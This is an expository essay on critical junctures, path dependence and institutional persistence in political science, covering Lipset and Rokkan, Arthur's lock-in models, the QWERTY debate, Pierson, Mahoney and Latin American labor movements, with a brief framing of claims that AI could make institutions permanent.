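# Critical junctures, institutional persistence and the claim that AI could make institutions permanent

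## What critical junctures and institutional persistence are

Historical institutionalism is a branch of political science that explains present institutions by the timing and order of past events. Its practitioners hold that a society often settles its institutions during a short period when several outcomes are possible, and that those institutions then sustain themselves for decades. They call the short period a critical juncture and its lasting effect a legacy. Researchers have used the idea to explain why countries differ in their party systems, political regimes and wealth.

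An institution is a set of formal or informal rules, together with the organizations that apply them, that shapes what people in a society do. Constitutions are institutions, and so are systems of wage bargaining between unions and employers. In the handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia also counts public policies and whole political regimes. The definition is so broad that anyone making a claim about a critical juncture has to say which institution they mean. A revolution may bring down a government but leave the courts much as they were, and a single institution can reach a turning point while the regime around it stays stable.

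*Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics* (Thelen, 1999) compares historical institutionalism with the rational choice and sociological approaches. Rational choice institutionalists usually assume that people pursue goals they already have. They see institutions mainly as ways to coordinate, which last as long as nobody can gain by departing from them alone. Sociological institutionalists stress shared understandings of proper conduct. Historical institutionalists study how a particular sequence of events produced an institution, and they argue that people form many of their interests inside institutions. The three approaches overlap, and Thelen describes considerable exchange of ideas among them.

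Historical institutionalists tend to start from a puzzle raised by a comparison, such as why industrial countries responded so differently to the oil shock of 1973. Thelen's model of good practice is Gregory Luebbert's 1991 study of Europe between the world wars. Luebbert found that social democracy gained a mass base where workers' parties allied with the landed peasantry, but where they failed to, the peasantry turned against the workers and fascism grew with its support. This hypothesis is specific enough for evidence to refute, which counters the charge that historical institutionalists merely tell stories.

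### Lipset and Rokkan's frozen party systems

*Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (Collier and Munck, 2022) traces the idea of a critical juncture to the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of historical "switchmen" choosing the tracks along which action then runs. The research tradition began with *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967), in which Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan asked why Western European democracies had such different sets of parties.

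They started from cleavages, the deep divisions in a society around which parties may form. Four mattered most in Europe. The building of national states set the central culture against the regions and minorities at the edges, and the state against the church. Industrialization set landowners against industrial entrepreneurs, and employers against workers. A cleavage could produce a party, but much depended on whether the authorities tolerated protest, who had the vote, and whether a new movement could win seats without joining an older one.

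Lipset and Rokkan explained the variety of party systems as the result of three "crucial junctures". During the Reformation, the struggle was over who controlled the church within the national territory. After 1789, it was over who controlled mass schooling, which the new states wanted and the churches regarded as theirs. In the early Industrial Revolution, the people building the state committed themselves to either landed or urban interests. Each juncture has two possible outcomes in the model, which gives eight types of alliance and opposition. Earlier outcomes carried over into later conflicts. Where the Counter-Reformation had strengthened the Catholic Church and tied it to the old regime, politics three hundred years later was divided between a secular, radical camp and a Catholic, traditionalist one. The conflict between workers and employers came last and made the party systems more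 alike, because working-class parties appeared in every country.

The account stops in the 1920s because Lipset and Rokkan thought little had changed since. They wrote that, with a few exceptions, the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the cleavages of the 1920s, and that many of the parties were older than most of their voters. They called this the "freezing" of the party alternatives, and admitted that they had no straightforward answer to how the parties had survived fascism, a second world war and great changes in how people lived.

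Their essay does contain parts of an answer. Established parties strongly influenced election law and favored rules that protected them. They also built loyalty among core supporters that outlasted any one election. Church and socialist movements went further by running their own unions, clubs and newspapers for their members. For close to a century, Dutch society was divided into three such networks, called "pillars", one Catholic, one orthodox Protestant and one secular. Later writers called these arrangements mechanisms of reproduction, meaning processes that keep an institution going after the events that created it are over.

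Scholars have questioned whether the party systems really froze. Lybeck (1985), in *Is the Lipset-Rokkan Hypothesis Testable?*, argued that Lipset and Rokkan had worded the claim in a way that no evidence could settle. Scholars have since judged the claim wrong for the years after the mid-1960s, and Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, treat the belief in frozen party systems as a mistake that became clear over time. Scholars had mostly assumed that the claim held for earlier decades until Emanuele and Marino (2025), in *Lipset and Rokkan meet data*, examined 353 elections in 17 countries between 1870 and 1967. For each cleavage, they measured how many votes went to parties on the side that had opposed the nation-builders and how rarely voters switched sides. They considered a cleavage well structured if those parties had high support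 and few voters switched.

The class cleavage kept strengthening rather than freezing, and by the 1960s it was nearly 13 points above its 1920s level. The church cleavage strengthened in the 1940s and the rural cleavage weakened in the 1950s, but both then returned to levels that the study could not distinguish from those of the 1920s. The cleavage between center and periphery looks flat on average only because rises in Italy and the United Kingdom offset falls in Finland and Germany. These figures measure votes, so they don't contradict the observation that many party organizations outlived the conditions in which they formed, though "frozen" is too strong a word for the politics around them.

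### Constant causes and historical causes

In *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe distinguished two kinds of causes that can make an institution last. Collier and Munck summarize the distinction in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (2017). A constant cause operates year after year, and the institution persists because the cause does. A historical cause operates for a time and stops, but the institution it produced keeps reproducing itself. Only historical causes fit the account of a critical juncture and its legacy.

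Their example comes from Latin America, where workers in isolated mines and oilfields have often been quick to strike. Suppose a country's unions remain militant for fifty years. The militancy may be a legacy of how the state first dealt with organized labor (a historical cause), or it may continue because the mines are still there (a constant cause). Both explanations predict militancy while the mines stay open, but only the first predicts that it will survive their closure. A long period of stability is therefore weak evidence that an institution reproduces itself, unless something outside it that might have sustained it has changed.

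In European party systems, it can be hard to tell a constant cause from the legacy of a critical juncture. Emanuele and Marino found that the class cleavage was better structured where the industrial working class was stronger, which suggests that a constant cause was at work alongside whatever the parties did to keep their voters. They also found that the church cleavage was much better structured in countries with many Catholics. The Catholic share of a population in 1950 may look like a constant cause, but it was in large part a legacy of the Reformation four centuries earlier.

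### The template of Collier and Collier

Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier (1991) turned these ideas into a procedure. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, the framework chapter of their book on labor movements in eight Latin American countries, lists what a researcher has to establish, from the conditions before a juncture to the end of its legacy.

The list begins with antecedent conditions, the circumstances that existed before the juncture and may have shaped its outcome. They are the baseline for judging any change, and they often include the legacy of an earlier juncture. They also raise the question of contingency, or how far the outcome could have been different given those conditions. If the balance of power between landowners and peasants had already decided how a state would treat its unions, the supposed juncture decided very little. Some scholars make high contingency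 part of the definition of a critical juncture. Others, including Collier and Munck, would have researchers establish the degree of contingency case by case. This seems safer, because defining junctures as highly contingent does not establish that anyone had a real choice.

A cleavage or crisis emerges from the antecedent conditions and triggers the juncture. Later versions of the template add sudden shocks as possible triggers. The trigger is easy to confuse with the juncture itself. In one of the examples that Collier and Munck discuss, the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a shock, and the critical juncture was the change in the American legal system that followed. Large shocks do not always produce a critical juncture. The Great Depression did not contribute directly to the developments that Collier and Collier traced in Latin America.

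A critical juncture is a period, short compared with its effects, in which institutions are set on one of several possible courses. In the Latin American study, it was each state's first sustained and at least partly successful attempt to support and shape an organized labor movement. A juncture can last for years and still count as short if its effects last for generations. According to Capoccia, its absolute length also matters, because the longer a juncture goes on, the more likely old constraints are to return and narrow what the people in charge can do.

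Collier and Collier divide the legacy of a critical juncture into three parts. The first is the mechanisms of production, the steps that lead from the juncture to a settled pattern. The legacy can form at once, as it did when Latin American states fixed their borders in the nineteenth century, or indirectly, as when a turn to the left provoked a coup that then gave way to a government of the center. The second part is the mechanisms of reproduction, which hold the pattern in place. The third is the stability of the legacy's core attributes, which requires the researcher to specify what stayed the same. Argentine politics, for example, was chronically unstable from the 1950s to the 1970s, but the instability had such a regular structure that Collier and Collier could treat it as a stable legacy.

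Events count as a critical juncture only if they leave a lasting legacy, however dramatic they are. The protests of 1968 were most explosive in France, but a conservative reaction largely reversed the changes they brought, and the political scientist Sidney Tarrow finds more lasting effects in Italy and the United States. Requiring a legacy helps keep scholars from seeing turning points everywhere. It also means that people living through a critical juncture cannot know that it is one. Scholars still disagree about whether the Latin American market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s have lasted long enough to qualify.

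The next step in the template is to consider rival explanations. The main rivals are constant causes, but antecedent conditions may also explain an outcome that a researcher has attributed to the juncture. A rival explanation weakens the case for the juncture even if it explains only part of the outcome. For example, if the mines account for half of a country's strikes, the legacy of the state's early labor policy is only half as important as it looked.

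The last item is the end of the legacy, which Collier and Collier say "inevitably must occur at some point". The sociologist Stanley Lieberson's point about chains of events helps show why. Even if an institution is very likely to reproduce itself at each step, the chance that it does so at every step falls quickly as the steps add up. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the chance that something that still exists will end in the next year. An institution with a constant hazard rate of 1 percent has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

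### Two senses of path dependence

Most accounts of how a legacy reproduces itself rely on path dependence, an idea political scientists took from economics. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complained that they used the term in two senses and seldom said which they meant.

In the broad sense, which Pierson takes from the historian William Sewell, path dependence means that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. For example, a union that has organized 40 percent of its potential members is in a different position if it used to have 10 percent than if it used to have all of them. This broad sense doesn't imply that a path is hard to leave, because an early step may matter by provoking a reaction in the opposite direction.

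In the narrow sense, which comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, path dependence means that once a country has started down a track, the costs of reversal are very high. Levi thought a tree was a better image than a path. Many branches grow from the same trunk, and climbers can turn around or move from one branch to another, and must do so if their branch dies, but they tend to follow the branch they started on.

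Pierson adopted the narrow sense and tied it to increasing returns, meaning that the more an option has been used, the more attractive it becomes compared with its rivals. Each step along a course then makes further steps along it more likely. This sense is more useful for studying persistence because it is falsifiable. With a constant hazard rate, almost every institution ends in the long run. But if each step makes reversal harder, the hazard rate may fall as the institution ages. It need not fall to zero, because reversal can remain possible, just as Levi's climber can still change branches with difficulty.

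Some writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could make institutions last for millions of years. To have even odds of surviving one million years, an institution would need an average risk of ending in any given year of less than one in a million. The claim may be that the arrival of such technology would be a critical juncture like the Reformation or the Industrial Revolution, with a legacy that lasts longer but is reproduced in the same ways and eventually ends. Or it may be that persistence itself would work differently, so that the end of the legacy, the last item in Collier and Collier's template, would no longer apply.

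## Formal models of self-reinforcement and Pierson's application to politics

Pierson's account of increasing returns draws on economic models in which small early events decide a lasting outcome. In these models, a course becomes hard to leave only under certain conditions, but political scientists have often borrowed the conclusions without checking whether those conditions hold for institutions.

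### The Polya urn

Pierson introduces increasing returns with a thought experiment called a Polya urn. A large urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same color. They repeat this until the urn is full.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red next is 2/3. The expected final share of red is also 2/3, because in this urn the expected final share always equals the current share. The chance that the first ten draws are all red is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 for ten heads in a row from a fair coin, because each red draw makes another more likely. After ten red draws, the urn holds eleven red balls and one black, the expected final share of red is 11/12, and black has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending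 up in the majority.

Later draws matter much less. The first draw moves the share of red by 17 percentage points, but a draw from an urn of 100 balls moves it by at most about one point. If 60 of those 100 balls are red, the final share of red has about a 95 percent chance of falling between 50 and 70 percent. Outside interference also has less effect later. Adding an extra red ball at the start raises the expected final share from 50 to 67 percent, while adding one to an evenly divided urn of 100 raises it by half a point.

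All draws from the urn are the same kind of event, and the early ones are decisive only because they come early. Pierson concludes that path dependence and critical junctures are separate ideas. A critical juncture seems to need a self-reinforcing process to make its effects last, but such a process can also start from a minor event that nobody at the time would have called a turning point.

The urn is a poor model of most institutions in one respect, because it can settle at any share. If it starts with one ball of each color, every final share is equally likely, so one color ends up with more than 99 percent of the balls in only 2 percent of trials. A country usually has one constitution or another rather than a share of each. Pierson concedes in a note that models with only two possible end states are probably closer to most social cases.

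A monopoly requires stronger feedback, in which the leading color's chance of being drawn is greater than its share. Suppose each color's chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls. A color with two thirds of the balls then has a 4/5 chance of being drawn next, so its share tends to rise. From some point on, every draw will be the same color.

Both versions also assume that balls never leave the urn and that nobody adds more from outside. The lasting result depends on these assumptions as much as on the feedback.

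### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how this stronger kind of feedback could arise from ordinary choices. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983) starts with an island where people acquire cars at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. As more drivers keep to one side, the benefit of joining them rises, until everyone drives on that side. An observer who knew every driver's preferences still couldn't predict which side that would be, because a small event, such as a dog running into the road, might decide it.

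*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989) brought the formal model to a wide audience. The model has two technologies, A and B. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each adopts one technology and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it.

Suppose that someone who prefers B gets 5 units more from it than from A when the two have equal numbers of users, and that each adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's payoff. If A is 30 users ahead, its lead is worth 3 units, and this person still chooses B. Once A's lead exceeds 50 users, it is worth more than 5 units, and the person chooses A. From then on, everyone chooses A, whichever technology they prefer, and its lead can only grow. This threshold is the extra payoff from the preferred technology (5)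 divided by the gain per adopter (0.1).

Before either technology reaches that point, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. Eventually one technology leads by 50, after about 2,500 arrivals on average. If people on both sides feel equally strongly, each technology wins half the time. If people who prefer A switch only when B leads by 50, but people who prefer B switch when A leads by 20, A wins about 71 percent of the time. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can therefore calculate each technology's chance of winning but can't predict the winner with certainty.

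Increasing returns are essential to this result. If returns diminish, so that each new user makes a technology less rewarding, people who prefer A start choosing B when A gets too far ahead. Neither technology's lead can grow beyond a limit, the two end up with equal shares, and accidents in the order of arrival cancel out. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good sites for dams run out.

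Arthur's basic model does not quite match Pierson's definition of path dependence, in which each step along a course makes the next more likely. The chance that the next person adopts A is one half until A's lead passes the threshold, and then it jumps to one. Someone who looked only at recent choices would see no sign of the jump before it happened. Arthur suggests that if the strength of preferences varied from person to person, the change would be gradual, with more people switching as the lead grew. That version is closer to Pierson's definition.

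Arthur called the final state "lock-in", meaning only that one technology wins all the new users, though writers on AI later gave the term a broader meaning. Lock-in in Arthur's sense can be reversed, but the subsidy needed grows with A's lead. When the lead is 51, a subsidy of a little more than 0.1 units would win back a person who prefers B. When the lead is 500, it would take more than 45 units. A small subsidy then has no effect, and Arthur warns that a large one may push the whole market to B.

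The cost of reversal also keeps rising only as long as adoption keeps improving the technology. Arthur points out that the two technologies may be able to share the market if the gains from experience run out, at a different level for each. Anyone who argues that an institution will become ever harder to remove therefore has to explain why its returns would keep increasing.

### Sources of increasing returns

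Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns, and Pierson builds on all of them. Large set-up costs give people a reason to stay with one option, because further use spreads the cost. Learning makes people better at what they already do. Coordination effects arise when each user benefits from others using the same option, as car owners benefit when other drivers keep fuel stations in business. Adaptive expectations lead people to back the option they think will win, which helps it win.

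The economist Douglass North argued that all four apply to institutions. A new legal system is expensive to set up. Lawyers and officials learn to work within it, businesses sign contracts that rely on it, and people obey its rules partly because they expect others to. North thought the effect was strongest where many institutions fit together, so that replacing one would mean adjusting the rest. The result need not be good for anyone else. If a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming better pirates. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, adds that a shared past helps people form matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone directing them.

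Some of the four sources explain persistence over centuries better than others. Puffert's *Path Dependence* calls the durability of equipment the most trivial cause of path dependence, since the effect ends when the equipment wears out. Arthur noted that learning can also run out. Coordination can last longer because each generation of users has the same reason to conform as the previous one.

Railway gauge is an example of self-reinforcement. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The engineer George Stephenson knew this width from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but railways almost never replace all their equipment at once, so new track and trains have to fit what is already there. Neighboring railways also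 gain from sharing a gauge because they can run trains on each other's lines. Many engineers would choose a wider gauge today but don't think conversion would be worth the cost.

### The dispute over the keyboard

The most famous example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard, the subject of a 1985 article by Paul David. Early typewriters had various layouts. In 1873, Christopher Sholes settled on one with QWERTY in the top row because it kept the typing bars from jamming. Manufacturers soon stopped using the design that jammed, but they kept the layout.

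In David's account, as Puffert retells it, QWERTY won because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. In the 1930s, August Dvorak introduced a layout that was supposed to be much faster, but it gained only a small following. David repeated a claim that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

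The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this story in 1990. They showed that the evidence for a dramatic advantage for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6 percent. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates about 10 percent. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that switching would cost more than it gained. However, they never addressed the typing schools, which David used to explain how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival machines but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered.

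Liebowitz and Margolis make a broader objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which separates three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than some alternative, though nobody could have known it at the time. In the third, the outcome is worse even though someone knew of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it. Only this third degree, where the error could have been remedied, conflicts with the standard economic view that rational choices lead to efficient outcomes. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because anyone who can see an avoidable loss can profit by preventing it.

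Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the point with a second example of Arthur's, in which everyone has the same preferences. Technology A gives the first user a payoff of 10 units, and the payoff rises by 1 unit for every ten adopters. Technology B starts at only 4 units but rises by 3 for every ten. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone after, although B would have had the higher payoff once it had passed 30 adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis then suppose that A and B are towns competing for firms. A sole landowner in town B could pay the first firms to come and recover the money later through higher rents. With 100 firms on their way, they calculate, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 units on inducements and A's owner only 1,450, so B should win. The owner of a patent could do the same for a new technology.

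This solution requires someone to know the payoffs in advance. Puffert notes that people usually could not foresee the payoffs in the cases that interest economic historians. The economist Kenneth Arrow likewise thought that Arthur's model applied where people form expectations from limited information.

Railway history has evidence for both sides. North American railways had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s but agreed on a common standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew. In Britain, small and antiquated coal wagons stayed in service for decades after the economist Thorstein Veblen ridiculed them in 1915. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Scott that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. Van Vleck defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries,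 but Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries.

The obstacle was partly legal. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. Property rights, which Liebowitz and Margolis rely on to correct errors, therefore helped to keep the old wagons in use. The railways would also have saved little until most of these wagons were gone. They disappeared only after the government nationalized the railways and the mines following the Second World War.

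How long an outcome lasts, and why, matters more for the study of persistence than whether it is efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis may be right that nobody should replace the QWERTY keyboard, but the reason is that so many people already use it, which is the kind of cause David described. Pierson similarly argues that a policymaker may reasonably ignore mistakes nobody could have avoided, but a social scientist who wants to know why societies developed as they did cannot.

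### Pierson's argument about politics

Pierson also argues that the objection has little force outside markets, even if it is correct within them. Nobody can patent a constitution, or raise venture capital to build a better court system and collect the profits. The patents, property rights and capital markets that are supposed to correct errors are themselves institutions, and Liebowitz and Margolis take their existence for granted. Pierson then describes four features of politics that make self-reinforcement especially common there.

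Pierson argues that politics is prone to self-reinforcement partly because it depends on collective action. A worker with a bad employer can look for another job alone, but a voter who dislikes every party can't start a successful new one without many others. Elections, coups and votes on legislation also tend to have a single winner, so people hesitate to support a cause unless they expect enough others to join. Organizers have to spend heavily before a group can support itself. All this favors groups that already exist. Pierson uses this to explain the frozen party systems that Lipset and Rokkan described. He also cites Theda Skocpol's finding that, of 40 large American voluntary associations founded before 1900, 10 still had a mass membership about a century later.

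The density of institutions in politics has a similar effect. Laws bind people who object to them as well as people who approve, and leaving the country is rarely practical. People adapt by acquiring skills, relationships and even identities that suit the existing rules, and the more they have adapted, the more they stand to lose if the rules change. Pierson objects to calling these adaptations sunk costs. Economists use that term for past spending that should no longer affect a decision, whereas a skill that suits the current rules remains useful as long as the rules remain.

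Pierson's third feature is that people who hold political authority can use it to change the rules in ways that give them more authority, so a small initial advantage may become a large one. None of Arthur's four sources corresponds to this feature. Drawing on John Gaventa's 1980 study of an Appalachian valley, Pierson adds that the process can be hard to see, because opponents stop resisting once they are sure they will lose, and the absence of open conflict may then look like consent.

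The fourth feature is that politics is opaque. Firms can look at prices and profits, but citizens have no comparable measure of whether a policy is working or which part of a complicated system is to blame. They tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and discount the rest. Because they share these beliefs with the people around them, political outlooks can reinforce themselves much as organizations do.

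Pierson expects self-reinforcement to be harder to reverse in politics than in markets. An inefficient firm may lose its customers to a competitor, but a badly run government agency seldom faces a rival that could replace it. People also learn more slowly from political decisions because the results are hard to judge.

Politicians' short time horizons also make it harder to change course, because the drawbacks usually come at once but the benefits may arrive after those responsible have left office. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, on the long-term financing of Social Security, the American public pension system. In 1981 Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

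Finally, people often design political rules to resist change. The European Union requires unanimity for some decisions, and amending the United States Constitution takes several supermajorities. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that people who create a public agency fear that their opponents will one day control it, so they may protect it with a structure that even they can't control. Governments also limit their own power to win trust. A monarch who lets parliament control taxation gives subjects more reason to invest, because they are less afraid of losing their wealth.

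### Limits of the argument

Pierson treats the three obstacles to reversal as intensifying increasing returns. They may well make institutions last longer, but unlike increasing returns, they do not make the hazard rate (the chance that an institution will end in a given year) fall as the institution ages. A rule requiring a two-thirds vote lowers that chance, but the rule is as strict in its hundredth year as in its first, so the chance does not keep falling. The same is true of weak competition and short time horizons, unless they become more pronounced over time. Cutting a constant hazard rate to a tenth makes institutions last ten times as long on average, but the rate is still constant. For it to fall with age, something has to accumulate, such as skills suited to the rules, the authority of those in power, or confidence that others will comply.

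Expectations can also weaken an institution. In Arthur's model, nobody reconsiders a choice, so a large lead is safe, but members of a party can leave. If they stay mainly because they expect others to stay, the departure of a few may persuade many more to go. Coordination effects can therefore keep an institution very stable for a long time and then speed up its collapse, and the long record of stability would give little warning.

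Pierson's claims about time horizons and about rules are also in some tension. If politicians care only about the next election, it is not obvious why they would bind governments decades later. Pierson acknowledges this in a note and suggests that interest groups worry more than politicians do about what happens after their side loses power. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on how much influence such groups have, which varies between countries and over time. Short horizons may also harm an existing institution if its upkeep is expensive now and the damage from neglect appears only later.

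Pierson himself raises the most important exception. Governments can compel everyone to change at the same moment, which people in a market would find very difficult. His example is the British government's introduction of the metric system. He regards it as a modest case because the change itself was fairly easy and the main problem was getting people to make it together. He doubts that governments will often be willing or able to force people to make difficult changes, and observes that revolutionary reform is rare in countries with well-established institutions.

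The case of the coal wagons suggests that the exception is somewhat wider than this. Replacing them required new equipment and an end to the collieries' legal rights, as well as coordination. Nationalization changed who owned the wagons and who would gain from modern ones, and the remedy followed quickly. Still, the old arrangement had lasted for decades after its faults became public, and ending it took an unusually large extension of state power.

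This exception also complicates Pierson's point about authority. A government can use its power to entrench its position, but it or its successor can use the same power to force a change of course. Both are difficult when many separate bodies can block a decision. If one person can change any rule, an institution may last only as long as that person wants it to. Concentrating authority therefore does not necessarily make institutions more durable, unless those in power can also control who succeeds them and what their successors want.

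Pierson's article mainly argues that self-reinforcement should be common in politics, and it contains few direct tests. He accepts that such tests are hard, because there are often many possible causes and only a few countries to compare. He writes that even a careful research design may be adequate only for fairly simple claims.

The later evidence on party systems is mixed. A cleavage subject to increasing returns should grow stronger over time, not merely persist. In Emanuele and Marino's figures, only the class cleavage did so consistently, and a constant cause may explain that. Pierson's critics have little evidence of their own in this area. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) maintain that claims that private markets lock in inferior outcomes have no empirical support, but say that less is known about what happens outside those markets.

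### Mahoney's four mechanisms of reproduction

Politics tends to be self-reinforcing, but researchers still need to explain what keeps a particular institution going. In *Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000), the sociologist James Mahoney distinguishes four mechanisms of reproduction, each of which fails in a different way.

| Mechanism | Why the institution continues | How the mechanism can fail |
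|---|---|---|
| Utility | People judge that keeping it serves them better than changing it | Competition or learning alters their calculation |
| Function | It meets a need of the wider social system | A shock changes what the system needs |
| Power | A powerful group benefits from it and defends it | The group grows weaker or its opponents grow stronger |
| Legitimacy | People believe that it is right or proper | Their beliefs change |

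In the economists' models, people keep a technology because switching would lower their utility. Typists keep QWERTY because the time and money spent relearning would outweigh the benefit, even if they might have preferred another layout when starting afresh. This mechanism would fail if retraining took very little time and money. It would also fail if people stopped typing, and QWERTY would then disappear without a better keyboard replacing it.

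Function is harder to establish, because a researcher must show that the wider system needs the institution and that this need helps keep it in place. Pierson warns against assuming that an institution arose because it is useful, and Mahoney's use of function avoids this mistake by separating an institution's origin from its survival. A court might be created by political accident and later become indispensable to businesses that rely on it to enforce contracts. But if businesses would have needed such a court regardless of earlier events, their need is a constant cause in Stinchcombe's sense, and the court's survival is not evidence for a critical juncture.

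An institution sustained by power can survive even if most people would be better off without it. The collieries' hold on the coal wagons was partly of this kind, since the law gave them rights they had reason to defend. Power can reinforce itself in the way Pierson describes, when the group that benefits uses its gains to secure more. But an arrangement that favors one group also gives everyone else a reason to oppose it. A war or an economic change that shifts resources to the opponents may bring it down, even if nobody's opinion of it has changed.

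Legitimacy works through belief. People who regard monarchy as the proper form of government may support it even when it brings them no benefit, and each peaceful succession makes the next seem more natural. This can protect an institution when it performs poorly. It also makes the institution vulnerable to changes in values, which would not affect a keyboard layout. Rulers who justify their position by a principle also give critics grounds for complaint when they violate it.

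Many institutions rely on more than one mechanism, which can make them much more durable. Suppose that either power or legitimacy alone can sustain a monarchy, that each fails in 1 percent of years, and that each recovers by the following year. If the failures are independent, both will occur in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. In practice they are unlikely to be independent. Defeat in war, for example, can weaken a ruling group, destroy public faith in it and change what the country needs from its government, all within a few months. An estimate of how long an institution will last therefore depends heavily on whether the same event can disable several of its mechanisms.

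### Bounded change

Thelen and others worried that arguments of this kind make societies look too static. The proportions in a Polya urn settle and then hardly move, while political life is full of change. Pierson agrees that the idea of a permanently frozen social landscape "hardly is credible" but denies that path dependence implies it. After a long period of self-reinforcement, people still make real choices, but some earlier options have become very difficult to adopt or have disappeared. Change is "bounded" in this sense until something erodes or overwhelms the mechanism of reproduction.

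Scholars often explain the end of an institution, after the fact, as the result of an outside shock. Pierson's account is more specific, in that the events most likely to end an institution are those that disrupt whatever has been reproducing it. A fall in the cost of retraining threatens a keyboard layout, and a shift in moral beliefs threatens a monarchy that depends on legitimacy. The disruption can also build up slowly, without any single event large enough to count as a shock.

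The urn can illustrate both ways a settled outcome may be reversed. If it holds 100 balls, 90 of them red, and someone adds 100 black ones, the share of red drops from 90 to 45 percent. Once the urn has grown to 10,000 balls, still 90 percent red, the same 100 black balls lower that share by less than one point. The older outcome is much safer against a shock of that size, but adding 10,000 black balls would still cut the share of red to 45 percent. Someone could also remove a red ball after every draw, and red would eventually lose its majority even though no single removal made a noticeable difference. The outcome is permanent only if nobody can ever do either of these things, and neither Arthur's model nor Pierson's argument gives a reason to expect that of a society.

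## Comparing countries: labor movements in Latin America and liberal reform in Central America

Researchers usually test whether a critical juncture left a lasting legacy by comparing countries that went through the same kind of change in different ways. Collier and Collier did this for eight Latin American countries in *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), the study for which they developed their template. They asked how governments brought organized labor into politics in the first half of the twentieth century, and how far the differences explain the parties and regimes that followed.

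### Eight countries in four pairs

In the early twentieth century, workers in Latin America's cities, mines and oilfields formed unions, many of them radical, and in several countries strikes turned into insurrections. Politicians began to debate the "social question" of what to do about organized labor. Collier and Collier treat each state's first sustained attempt to support and shape unions as the critical juncture, and call it the incorporation period. During this period, states legalized unions, created a system of industrial relations, and influenced which parties unions could work with.

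They sort the eight cases by who carried out the incorporation and whose support that group wanted. In Brazil and Chile, authoritarian governments did it mainly to control workers and keep unions out of party politics. In the other six countries, a party or political movement wanted workers' support and made larger concessions to get it. In Uruguay and Colombia, this was a faction of an old party looking for votes. In Peru and Argentina, it was a new populist movement built largely on the unions. In Mexico and Venezuela, populists also organized peasants, which threatened landowners' property and made more powerful enemies.

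| Countries and incorporation periods | Type of incorporation | Reaction | Party system and regime that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (1930–45), Chile (1920–31) | Control by an authoritarian state | Politics opens after the ruler falls; reforming coalitions form and break up | Many parties, increasingly polarized; coups in 1964 and 1973 |
| Mexico (1917–40), Venezuela (1935–48) | Populist party mobilizes workers and peasants | Conservative turn inside Mexico's ruling party; coup in Venezuela in 1948 | Dominant parties near the center keep union support; civilian rule lasts |
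| Uruguay (1903–16), Colombia (1930–45) | Faction of a traditional party seeks workers' votes | Conservatives halt reform in Uruguay in 1916, and a coup follows in 1933; civil violence and then military rule in Colombia | Two old parties keep winning elections, with weak ties to unions; coup in Uruguay in 1973, restricted civilian rule in Colombia |
| Peru (1939–48), Argentina (1943–55) | Populist party mobilizes workers but few peasants | Coups in 1948 and 1955; new rulers ban the populist party | Stalemate between populists and the army; repeated coups |

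Much of the argument about what followed depends on the unions' ties to political parties. For Collier and Munck, the key questions are whether unions were linked to parties of the center or the left, whether those parties had a majority of voters, and whether they could take office if they won. In Mexico and Venezuela, unions backed a party that moved to the center, won elections and governed. In Peru and Argentina, they backed a party that could win elections, but the army would not let it govern.

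In Brazil and Chile, a conservative juncture helped to produce a more radical labor movement. This is the least intuitive of the outcomes, and a researcher who assumed that a legacy must resemble the juncture behind it would have missed the connection. The two countries' governments had tried hardest to keep unions out of politics, so no center party had earned workers' loyalty. When politics opened up again, parties further to the left were free to recruit workers. Those parties could not win a majority alone, their alliances with the center kept failing, and politics polarized until the army intervened.

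The countries in each pair have more similar party systems than regimes. Uruguay fell under a dictatorship in 1973, while Colombia kept its civilian government. Collier and Munck suggest separating the unions' ties to parties, which are central to the legacy, from regime stability in the 1960s and 1970s, which is less closely connected to the juncture. The distinction is reasonable, but it also keeps the difference between Uruguay and Colombia, the pair that fits the argument least well, from counting against it.

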